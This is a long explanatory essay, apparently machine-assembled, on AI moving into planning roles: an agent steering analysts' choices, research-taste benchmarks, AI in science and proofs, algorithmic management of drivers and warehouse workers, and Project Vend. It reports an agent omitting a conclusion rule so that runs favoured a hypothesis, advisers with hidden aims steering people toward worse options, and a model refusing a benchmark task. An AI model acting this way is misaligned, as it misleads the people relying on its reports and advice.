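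In the same study, the share of Claude Code runs that reported support for the hypothesis rose from 10 to 90 percent when the agents were told to look for it, although the estimates hardly changed. The share rose because Claude Code left out the rule for converting estimates into a conclusion. A rule like the Greenfields threshold can therefore protect the final step if the analyst keeps applying it, but it doesn't protect against bias in earlier choices.

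### Fewer mistakes in the agent's work

People who did the task without the agent made serious mistakes in their methods or code in 55 percent of analyses and took a median of 90 minutes, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial. Among people who used the agent, 6 percent of analyses had serious mistakes, and the median time was 65 minutes.

This comparison is much weaker evidence than the coin-flip comparison because people chose whether to use the agent. Those who declined may have had less practice with modern tools or less interest in the task, and either could make their work slower and lead to more mistakes. The gap is large enough that the agent probably helped, but we can't tell by how much.

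If it did help, a manager would see better work in less time and no sign of a problem. Expertise does help people find mistakes. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) studied 20 professionals who used the same agent for a data-science hiring test. People who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions, while experts more often gave up some progress to break down the problem and examine the agent's output. But weighting farms by production is not a mistake, so a reviewer who looks only for errors will approve it, as KIberblick points out.

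### Whether it is unreasonable to defer

If both options are defensible, accepting the agent's choice doesn't make the analysis wrong. The agent gave honest arguments, and we want experts who work together to persuade each other with good arguments. Herdagdelen and colleagues can't tell whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Participants also had only an hour, and their client was imaginary, so they had little reason to search for objections. Someone whose recommendation could cost real farmers their subsidy might have asked more questions.

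But defensible options can benefit different people. Weighting by production favors whatever suits the large farms, while weighting per farm counts a smallholder the same as an estate. The cooperative's members should arguably make that choice, but an analyst who makes it without noticing can't ask them.

Deferring to the agent can also make agreement among analysts weaker evidence. When the agent was not assigned a lean, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If ten teams consult the same agent and reach the same conclusion, a board may think it has ten independent opinions when it has something closer to one. Herdagdelen and colleagues warn that this could create false consensus and weaken the independence of AI safety reviews. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Codex varied its methods as much as human teams did and Claude Code varied them more, which makes that outcome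 less certain. But an agent that tries many methods on its own may still recommend the same one to people who ask.

People also follow AI advisers towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people, some of whom consulted an adviser with a hidden aim to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Between 76 and 87 percent of people still called them helpful.

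People don't always defer to AI, however. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people checking facts responded too little to AI predictions, largely because they overrated their own information. Fact-checkers may have differed from the Greenfields analysts because they quickly form an opinion on a claim, while the analysts often had no opinion when the agent gave its own.

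### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Their model explains how a boss can keep all the formal authority but lose much of the real authority.

A boss and a subordinate are looking for a project. The boss finds out which project is best for her with probability E, which depends on her effort, and the subordinate finds out which is best for him with probability e. If she succeeds, she picks her best project. If only he succeeds, he proposes his, and she approves it because it may suit her too and she knows of nothing better. He therefore makes the decision with probability (1 − E)e.

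Suppose that her best project is worth 100 to her. His favorite is also hers with probability α, and is otherwise worth nothing to her. If her effort costs 50E², her expected payoff is

100E + 100α(1 − E)e − 50E²,

which is highest when E = 1 − αe. Take α = 0.8. If he finds his favorite half the time, she sets E at 0.6, and he makes 20 percent of the decisions. If he finds it 90 percent of the time, she sets E at 0.28, and he makes 65 percent of them. Her payoff rises from 58 to about 76, so it makes sense for her to investigate less and approve more.

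The Greenfields analysts were in the boss's position. They could overrule the agent at any point and they signed the recommendation, but the agent's lean determined most of the analytical choices. This arrangement works for the boss because she and her subordinate usually want the same thing. In the trial, coin flips set the agent's lean, so it had no link to the analyst's own preferences, and no participant suspected this. An agent's usual lean may match an analyst's preferences more closely, but an analyst who hasn't formed a view can't check.

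The model also assumes that more effort would reveal the best project, but no amount of extra data would determine how an analyst should weight small farms against large ones. To regain real authority over that decision, the analyst has to form a preference, and may not realize that one is needed.

The distinction also applies to coding sessions. When a user accepts the approach that an agent suggests, the user holds the planning role but the agent supplies the plan. That session looks like bottom-up automation if we judge by who approves the work, but it is closer to top-down if we judge by whose preference prevails. A legal duty to let a person override a system protects the person's formal authority, but it doesn't ensure that they have a view of their own.

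### Remedies and the evidence for them

Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that tools should point out judgment calls as they arise, and that analysts should state their own assumptions. An agent could give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving its own. The trial randomized only the leans, so it didn't test any of these ideas.

People who had already taken a side kept it 40 percent of the time when the agent disagreed, and gave way in the other 60 percent of cases. Across all decisions, people went against the agent only 14 percent of the time. Asking for the analyst's view first may therefore help, though people who volunteered an opinion probably held it more firmly than people who give one because the software asked.

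Netflix already has an agent for this kind of analysis that starts from the analyst's plan (InfoQ, 2026). The analyst frames the question and evaluates the results, while the agent does repetitive work such as testing how sensitive the results are to the assumptions. Netflix found the agent competitive with other systems on a standard dataset. This is evidence about its accuracy but doesn't show whether analysts who use it think independently.

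Turner recommends a file of standing instructions telling the agent to make each choice explicit and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before he signs an analysis, he also wants to know how its conclusions would change under the alternatives. An agent could run all sixteen combinations in the invented Greenfields example in a few minutes. But *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), which describes using Claude Code to vary the main decisions in one of the author's own studies, points out that the analyst still has to work out what to conclude from the whole set. In the Greenfields example, five results would support the service, five would oppose it and six would be inconclusive, so someone would still have to decide how much the small farms matter.

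Herdagdelen and colleagues also advise organizations to identify which decisions need a person's independent judgment and to set aside time for them. This time would use up some of the 25 minutes that the agent's users saved.

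## Scientific and AI research: who chooses the direction

A board gave the analysts in the Greenfields trial their question, but researchers usually have to find their own. Many people expect finding questions to be the last part of research that AI takes over. Two hypothetical projects illustrate the levels at which a researcher makes decisions.

| Level | In a biology laboratory | In AI research |
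|---|---|---|
| Question | Could an existing drug slow a form of blindness? | Can a small language model learn as much from less text? |
| Hypothesis | The disease slows if cells in the eye clear away more waste | Repetitive pages in the training text add nothing |
| Experiment design | Which drugs to test, at what dose, on which cells | Which pages to remove, and what to compare the result with |
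| Running | Growing cells, adding drugs, operating instruments | Writing code and training the models |
| Interpretation | Whether the difference is real, and what to try next | Whether the difference is real, and what to try next |

Running the experiment is execution, and the other levels are planning. Interpreting the results comes last but belongs near the top of the hierarchy, because it determines what the researcher tries next. AI researchers often call skill at these choices "research taste". *TastyBench*, a project on measuring taste in language models, classes experiment design and the analysis of results as tactical taste, or "choosing how to climb the mountain". A researcher also has to choose which problem to work on.

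### An experiment that holds execution fixed

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results when a separate agent does all the programming. It has eight open-ended tasks from AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. Scores on each task can rise far above what experts achieve, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that developers can't train on them.

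The model under test plays the Researcher, which describes an experiment in words. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on a single AI chip and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. It never sees the code and cannot run anything itself. The work ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Oxford. At least two attempted each task, with the same Coder and limits. The experts were paid to read up on the field beforehand but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

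If each model wrote its own code, a higher score could come from better ideas or from fewer bugs. Every Researcher used the same Coder, so most of the difference in scores must come from what the Researcher chose to try and what it concluded. Separating the roles could have handicapped models that reason better while writing code, so Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do both jobs. It did about as well as it had with the separate Coder.

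They measure taste by how much computing a Researcher needs. If the best expert takes all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model instead takes all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours to match 40 hours of the best expert's work. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The 95 percent confidence interval for the multiplier is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because multipliers varied greatly between tasks and there were only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused to do. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend, which is that the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with about every 14 months before.

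Final scores, relative to the experts' scores, have doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved much faster at reaching a good result efficiently than at reaching a better one. The multiplier doesn't show this because it doesn't measure how far a model's final score exceeds the expert's.

The strongest human attempts were also better at one part of interpretation, telling real gains from luck. These experts first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it had less basis for making this distinction.

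### What the tasks leave out

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the questions, and a formula determined what counted as a good answer. In altered versions of four tasks, they told the Researcher that the Coder would compute a score, but not how. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had known the scoring rule. Still, working out what success means takes a higher level of planning than most of TasteVal requires.

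Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model compare 540 of the AI Researchers' chosen solutions with the published literature, and none contained a new component. The experts' solutions contained none either, as 20 percent tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent altered a known part. A task that allows 40 hours on one chip may not reward invention.

InnovationEval, a test by the research organization Epoch AI, requires models to choose a research direction. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to find a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved at most 15 percent of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The early results cover only one technique. Epoch AI selected it after its inventors had succeeded, and we don't know how many other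 human teams tried for something similar and failed.

A model's choice between research projects is even harder to score. Anthropic's test of this, *TASTE*, has 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced researchers judged which proposal in each pair was better, and the model being tested has to pick the same one. Other researchers agree with those judgments about 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60 percent of the time at its highest reasoning effort and 48 percent at its lowest.

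Researchers' first opinions, however, agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement rose after they discussed the proposals and the team kept only the ratings the researchers felt sure of. A reader of the announcement objected that the models got no such discussion, and the team confirmed this. The weak initial agreement matters more for the question of direction, because if experts don't agree on which project is better, nobody has a reliable standard for training a model to choose projects or for noticing when its choices have become better than theirs.

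This gap also limits what we can infer from the three-month doubling. Jaffe and Sherburn put their figures into an existing forecast of AI progress, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI's taste in large-scale research improves as fast as it does on their small, quickly scored tasks. If AI's ability to choose problems improves more slowly, they note, the result is only an upper bound on the pace.

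### Who steers at the AI companies

AI companies' own research covers every level of the task hierarchy, including choosing what to work on. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development at Google DeepMind, with people still involved, but it found no significant end-to-end acceleration.

According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes more than 75 percent of the laboratory's production code. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September. But about 88 percent of changes needed a person to guide the AI repeatedly or contribute to the work. If the 91 and 88 percent figures describe the same changes, at least 79 percent of those changes had both heavy AI involvement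 and this kind of human help.

That looks like bottom-up automation, but the 88 percent doesn't measure what the people contributed. An engineer who corrects a file name and one who rejects the whole approach both count as intervening. The figure also covers changes to code, but many decisions about direction, such as whether to train a larger model or collect more data, happen before anyone starts coding.

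Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit in an interview published on November 29, describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and faster releases. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that AI helps with tasks such as designing models, tuning settings, generating training data and finding bugs, and that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs by itself.

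His remarks and the October report are partly compatible. AI can speed up many steps without speeding up the whole process if the remaining steps limit the pace, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. But Kavukcuoglu credits AI with a larger part in the laboratory's progress than the report does, and he spoke less than two weeks after the last of the four launches. The report is better evidence because it includes measurements.

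OpenAI's figures also show that AI doesn't climb the levels in order. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. So they do better at monitoring experiments, which sounds like supervision, than at some of the underlying programming. OpenAI says that people are still central to AI development.

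Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026). The TasteVal Researchers show that leading a project does not require having chosen it.

### AI proposes and people do the bench work

Laboratory biology comes closer to top-down automation, because software can read papers and suggest experiments but usually can't do the physical lab work. In 2025, the research non-profit FutureHouse presented Robin, a system that covers most of the levels in the biology column of the table above. People chose the disease it worked on, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

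Robin searched the literature and proposed making a layer of cells behind the retina better at clearing away waste. It suggested a laboratory test and drugs to try. Scientists then grew the cells, added the drugs and measured how much material the cells took up. Robin analyzed the data, proposed another experiment to find out why one drug had worked, and suggested more drugs to test. The most promising was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

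The scientists posed the question and did the lab work, while the AI supplied the hypothesis, much of the design and the analysis. In Ide and Talamàs's terms, the AI was the solver and people were the front-line workers. The scientists were better placed than the Greenfields analysts to find out if the advice was bad, because they could test a hypothesis on cells, whereas no experiment can determine how much weight a small farm deserves. The results come from cells, so they don't show that ripasudil would help a patient.

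Google's Co-Scientist works similarly. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* (2026) describes it as a group of specialized agents that repeatedly generate, evaluate and refine hypotheses, and lists its work on antimicrobial resistance, plant immunity and liver fibrosis. In one well-known case, a team at Imperial College London asked the system a question about how resistance spreads between bacteria. Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with AI* (2026) promotes the result as a major breakthrough that took the scientists ten years and that the system reproduced in two days.

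That comparison overstates what the software did. During the ten years, the team worked out which question was worth asking and ran the experiments that showed the answer was right. The software spent two days producing a hypothesis that the team could recognize as correct. A laboratory that didn't already know the answer would have received the same hypothesis as one of several suggestions, and would have had to test it.

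Research work is now piling up at the testing stage. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. But the scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to verify AI's output. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that AI helps less with laboratory work. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), from Google DeepMind, whose staff worked on the survey, calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the new bottleneck.

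When a laboratory has more hypotheses than it can test, someone has to choose which ones to test. That choice gives people real control over the direction of research if they can compare the hypotheses themselves. Co-Scientist both generates and evaluates hypotheses, so a busy laboratory might test the ones the system ranks highest. The scientists would still approve every experiment, but the software's rankings would determine the direction of their research.

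### What researchers ask AI to do

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists looking for a direction often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

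So the AI has the most influence at the earliest stage, when the scientist has the least to compare its suggestions with. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task required greater expertise. We can't tell from the messages whether the scientists checked the other answers elsewhere. The study's three researchers all work for OpenAI, and the participants had enrolled in the company's plan for academics, so the participants were probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues.

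Social scientists mostly delegate execution to AI. In February and March, Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers surveyed 1,260 researchers who work with quantitative data for Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026). Of these, 81 percent had used AI in their research, but only 20 percent used a coding agent more than once a week.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Agent users who have AI write analysis code | 97% |
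| Other AI users who have AI write analysis code | 77% |
| AI users who have it draft prose | About a third |
| Economists who use agents | 39% |
| Public health researchers who use agents | 6% |

After writing code, the most common uses were editing prose, getting advice on methods, and finding background on earlier research. Advice on methods is a planning task, and the Greenfields trial shows how strongly an agent's preference can influence it. A researcher who reports using AI only for code may also be delegating decisions about the analysis, because an agent that writes an analysis has to choose how to treat missing answers and unusual cases.

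More than a quarter of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers used agents, more than twice the share among tenured professors. In many projects, a professor chooses the question and a student runs the analysis, so the people whose work the agent can do are adopting it first. Whether they gain depends on how they use the time the agent saves. A student could develop their own questions, or could end up only passing the professor's instructions to the agent.

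Agent users had posted about 75 percent more working papers over the previous six months than others in their field at the same career stage. They had started about 10 percent more projects but had not submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic warns that early adopters may already have been more productive, and it recruited respondents by offering access to Claude, which probably attracted enthusiasts. It is running a randomized experiment to find out what the agents contribute. Even among these respondents, 70 percent were more optimistic about AI's effect on paper production than on their field.

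### Guiding a proof that nobody has fully read

Mathematics has no bench work, and a computer can check a finished proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. His account describes in unusual detail who did which level of the work.

Alpöge chose the question, which he had planned to work on since he was a student, and the initial approach. He had two ideas that worked together in a simplified version of the problem, and he steered Claude to a setting in the real problem where the same combination might work. Claude then began to supply major steps of its own. For a sum over X numbers, for example, it proposed linking about √X copies of one construction in a chain, and Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would astonish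 other mathematicians. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

He did the top-level work alone at the start and shared it by the end, since deciding which construction to try is planning in mathematics. He also says he has little mastery of some of the mathematics involved and paraphrased an AI summary to describe those parts. This is one participant's recollection, and Claude compiled the accompanying timeline, so the exact division of credit is uncertain.

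However, others could check the result, because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checking all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, by the next day. His checks, which included a second, independently written checking program, finished without errors. A person still had to confirm that the five theorems in the files say what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, but those statements are short enough to read.

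Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with help from Claude and other AI systems. The Lean proof is complete, but the guide leaves thirteen intermediate claims unproved in ordinary mathematical language. Alpöge could have published a complete written version, but decided that its more than 250,000 pages would be unreadable. Mathematicians can already rely on the theorem in their own work, but to choose which problem to try the method on next, they will need to understand why it works or ask Claude.

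## Ride-hailing, warehouses and AI-run shops: software that directs people

Ride-hailing software chooses the driver for each trip and sets the fare, and a person drives the car. Ride-hailing is the strongest workplace case of top-down automation, and it began about a decade before ChatGPT. When AI proposes a laboratory experiment, by contrast, a scientist still decides whether to run it.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do some or all of a human manager's work. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines it to include software with or without AI. For example, a rule that suspends every driver whose rating drops below a fixed number needs no machine learning, but it still replaces a manager's decision.

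### What the software decides and what people still do

Ride-hailing splits up work that a taxi firm used to divide between a dispatcher, an owner and a driver.

| Decision or task | Taxi firm with a radio dispatcher | Ride-hailing app |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks up the passenger | Dispatcher | Software |
| What the trip costs | Meter, at rates the city sets | Software |
| Which way to drive | Driver | Software suggests a route |
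| How well the driver is doing | Owner, from complaints | Software, from passengers' ratings |
| Whether to suspend the driver | Owner | Software, or staff acting on its warnings |
| When to work | Owner and driver | Driver |
| Driving and dealing with the passenger | Driver | Driver |

Matching drivers with passengers is a planning problem that suits a computer. Suppose two passengers request rides at once. Driver A is two minutes from the first and three from the second, while driver B is four minutes from the first and nine from the second. If the firm sends the nearest driver to the first passenger, the passengers wait 2 + 9 = 11 minutes in total. If it sends A to the second and B to the first, they wait 3 + 4 = 7. A human dispatcher could work this out for two cars but not for two thousand. Driver A sees only an offer for the more distant passenger and can't tell whether it helps the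 whole city or only the company.

Drivers can usually decline an offer, but declining has consequences. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), of the campaign group Human Rights Watch, report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that drivers in a dozen countries accepted rides they thought unsafe because they feared that refusing would lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk.

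Warehouse workers have even less choice. Software divides customers' orders among the pickers who collect the goods, chooses the sequence of shelves and shows each picker the next location on a handheld scanner. Every scan records the time, so the software can compare the picker's speed with a target. In some warehouses, robots bring the shelves to a picker who stays at one station, and the flow of shelves sets the pace.

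Amazon has monitored its warehouse workers in great detail. France's data protection regulator fined the company's French warehouse business in December 2023, objecting to an indicator that flagged anyone who scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. In 2019, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge on documents showing that an Amazon system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without a supervisor's input, although Amazon said supervisors could override it. Pickers still had to find the right item in a crowded bin, grip it without damaging it and notice if a bottle was leaking.

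### Two separate losses

Software can take over the manager's job of allocating work, and it can also make the worker's expertise unnecessary. A taxi driver who uses satellite navigation but finds her own passengers no longer needs to know the streets, yet nobody allocates her work. Software does allocate work to a London cab driver who takes jobs from an app, but he still has the expertise he gained by memorizing some 25,000 streets for the licensing exam. Ride-hailing removed the need for both the dispatcher and the knowledge of the streets.

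Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, studied taxi drivers in Japan who used software that suggested where to look for passengers. The software reduced the time less skilled drivers spent driving empty but didn't help skilled drivers, which narrowed the productivity gap between them by 14 percent. Drivers could ignore the suggestions, so the software reduced the value of experience without giving orders.

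Because drivers no longer need the expertise, ride-hailing counts as automation in Autor's sense, and the framework he developed with Thompson predicts more drivers and lower pay. *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) found roughly that. After Uber entered US cities, employed taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10 percent relative to those of comparable workers, while the number of self-employed drivers grew. But Uber also got around the licensing limits that had kept taxis scarce, so lost expertise can't fully explain these changes.

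Ride-hailing resembles Ide and Talamàs's firm with an AI solver and human workers. But their solver helps only when a worker asks a question, while a dispatching program assigns work without being asked. Autor calls their model formally elegant but "profoundly reductive", and one good reason to agree with him is that the model gives authority no role.

### How common these systems are

The OECD's employer survey covered France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. It questioned more than 6,000 mid-level managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. The survey found that 90 percent of companies in the United States and 79 percent in the European countries had adopted algorithmic management, according to New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge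 of Everyday Work*.

Those figures are high partly because the survey counted many kinds of tool. Of the 15 uses the OECD lists, four instruct workers (such as by allocating schedules or assigning clients), seven monitor them (such as by tracking their location or the tone of their calls), and four evaluate them. A shop that uses software to draw up the weekly rota therefore counts as an adopter, as does a warehouse that times every scan. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* reports that evaluation tools were very common only in the United States.

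In these companies, software seems mostly to augment managers, whereas ride-hailing apps replace them. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, the survey's working paper, reports that managers thought the software often improved their decisions and their own job satisfaction. But they also complained that it was unclear who was accountable, that the software didn't protect workers' health well enough, and that they couldn't easily follow its logic. A manager who can't follow the logic of a schedule can't do much to oversee it.

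### Productivity, pay and injuries

*Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (Cramer and Krueger, 2016) found that UberX drivers were more productive than taxi drivers in several US cities. The share of working time they spent with a passenger in the car was about 30 percent higher, and the share of miles was about 50 percent higher. Cramer and Krueger credit better matching, but also Uber's size, its flexible prices and working hours, and inefficient taxi regulation. Customers also wait less, and drivers waste less fuel.

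Whether drivers share in the gains depends on who sets the price. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), by Reuben Binns and colleagues, analyzed trip records that 258 British Uber drivers obtained from the company. After Uber began varying fares and drivers' pay trip by trip, the drivers earned less per hour and waited longer between jobs, and Uber took a larger share of the fare. The drivers volunteered their data, so they may not be typical. Couriers can earn much less. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, whose pay after expenses came to under €4 an hour, roughly a third of France's minimum wage.

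*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40 percent lower in those with robots, but less severe injuries were about 77 percent higher. Robots save people from walking long distances and pulling heavy carts, but a picker who stands still and repeats the same movements at a faster pace can strain a shoulder or wrist. Part of the harm therefore comes from the pace managers program into the system, which they could lower.

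### Contesting a decision

Workers have the most trouble when the software makes a mistake about them. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. About one respondent in seven therefore lost income over something they turned out not to have done, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

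European privacy law restricts decisions that software takes alone when they seriously affect a person. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this rule. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software temporarily blocked accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority says Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber has appealed against the fine. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* describes it as the second-largest so far under the EU's data protection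 law.

Adding a person does not solve the problem if that person approves whatever the software flags. In an earlier case, Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the dismissals of several drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that the court found these reviews merely symbolic, and that Uber could not cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold information explaining the decisions. In October 2023, a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply.

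### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) sets stricter rules for companies that organize work through apps. It also presumes that people whose work is controlled by a platform are its employees, unless the company proves otherwise. Its rules on software specify which decisions a machine may make and which need a person.

| Matter | What the directive requires |
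|---|---|
| Assigning work and setting pay | Software may decide, but the platform must tell workers how the system works |
| Restricting, suspending or closing an account | A person must take the decision |
| Explaining a decision | The worker can speak to a competent person and, for serious decisions, get written reasons |
| Reviewing a decision | The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks, and correct a decision that broke the worker's rights |
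| Overseeing the system | People with the training and authority to override it must assess its effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives |
| Emotions, private conversations, likely union activity | The platform may not process data on these |

The directive lets software handle matching, pricing and scheduling, and requires a person mainly when a decision could end someone's income. A driver can demand a human explanation for a low-paid trip but can't insist that a human dispatcher choose the next one. The ban on processing private conversations and predicting union activity also protects workers who organize against the software's rules. As an example of such rules, Simet and Bacciarelli describe a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court that Deliveroo's system unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even because of sickness or a strike.

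The directive applies only to platforms, so a warehouse that employs its pickers directly falls outside it. Privacy law may also loosen. According to PPC Land, a European Commission proposal from November 2025 would let companies rely on software alone for some decisions even where a person could have made them.

EU directives take effect through national laws, and most governments missed the deadline of December 2, 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met it, according to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. Unions fear some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections, according to *Only four EU countries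 met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The Commission can take late governments to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

Germany had not even published a draft. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes a gap there that the directive alone may not close. Food-delivery platforms can use riders who work for subcontractors, so the company whose software directs them is not their employer. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly.

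### Why the order reverses

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained that animals have spent hundreds of millions of years evolving the ability to see and move, so these skills feel effortless to us, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard.

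Dispatching is abstract in the sense that its inputs are locations and times, which drivers' phones already report, and its result is a number of minutes, available almost at once. The reinforcement-learning exposure index ranks air traffic controllers and railroad yardmasters highly for the same reason. Fitting a suitcase into a full trunk takes no difficult reasoning, but a machine needs dexterous hands to do it.

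Cost also favors automating the top of the hierarchy. One dispatching program can serve a whole city, but each car needs its own driver or its own set of sensors. Suppose drivers cost $20 an hour and a driverless car can work 6,000 hours a year, as much as three full-time drivers. The car pays for itself if its equipment and support cost less than $120,000 a year. If drivers will work for $8 an hour, the limit falls to $48,000. Low pay therefore delays the replacement of workers by machines, and a law that raises couriers' pay could speed it up.

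### Whether machines are closing the lower end

Driverless taxis show that tasks at the bottom of the hierarchy aren't permanently protected from automation. By April 2025, Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was providing more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in US cities. That was still far fewer than Uber, which then handled more than 30 million trips and deliveries a day. Autor names driving as an area where people may be able to add value only temporarily.

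When a Waymo car meets a situation it can't interpret, it sends a question to a remote worker and uses the answer to decide how to proceed. In Ide and Talamàs's terms, the ride-hailing firm used AI to allocate work to human drivers, while the driverless firm uses AI as front-line workers and a human as the solver. This puts people back in a role higher in the hierarchy, but there are far fewer such jobs than there were drivers. People also still clean and repair the cars.

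Warehouses are moving in the same direction more slowly. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, when it employed about one and a half million people. Most of the robots move shelves or parcels. A newer one, Vulcan, has a sense of touch, and Amazon says it can pick and stow about three quarters of the types of item in its warehouses. It leaves the more awkward items to people, whose work then requires dexterity but no more authority than before.

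### Project Vend

Matching drivers with passengers is one narrow planning task. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, let an AI make almost all the decisions in a small business. In spring 2025, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions, which told it to make a profit from products it could buy from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

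Claudius chose the products, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers through the office messaging system. It had no body, so it sent messages asking for physical help, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves. This is a clear example of top-down automation, although the staff were also running the experiment.

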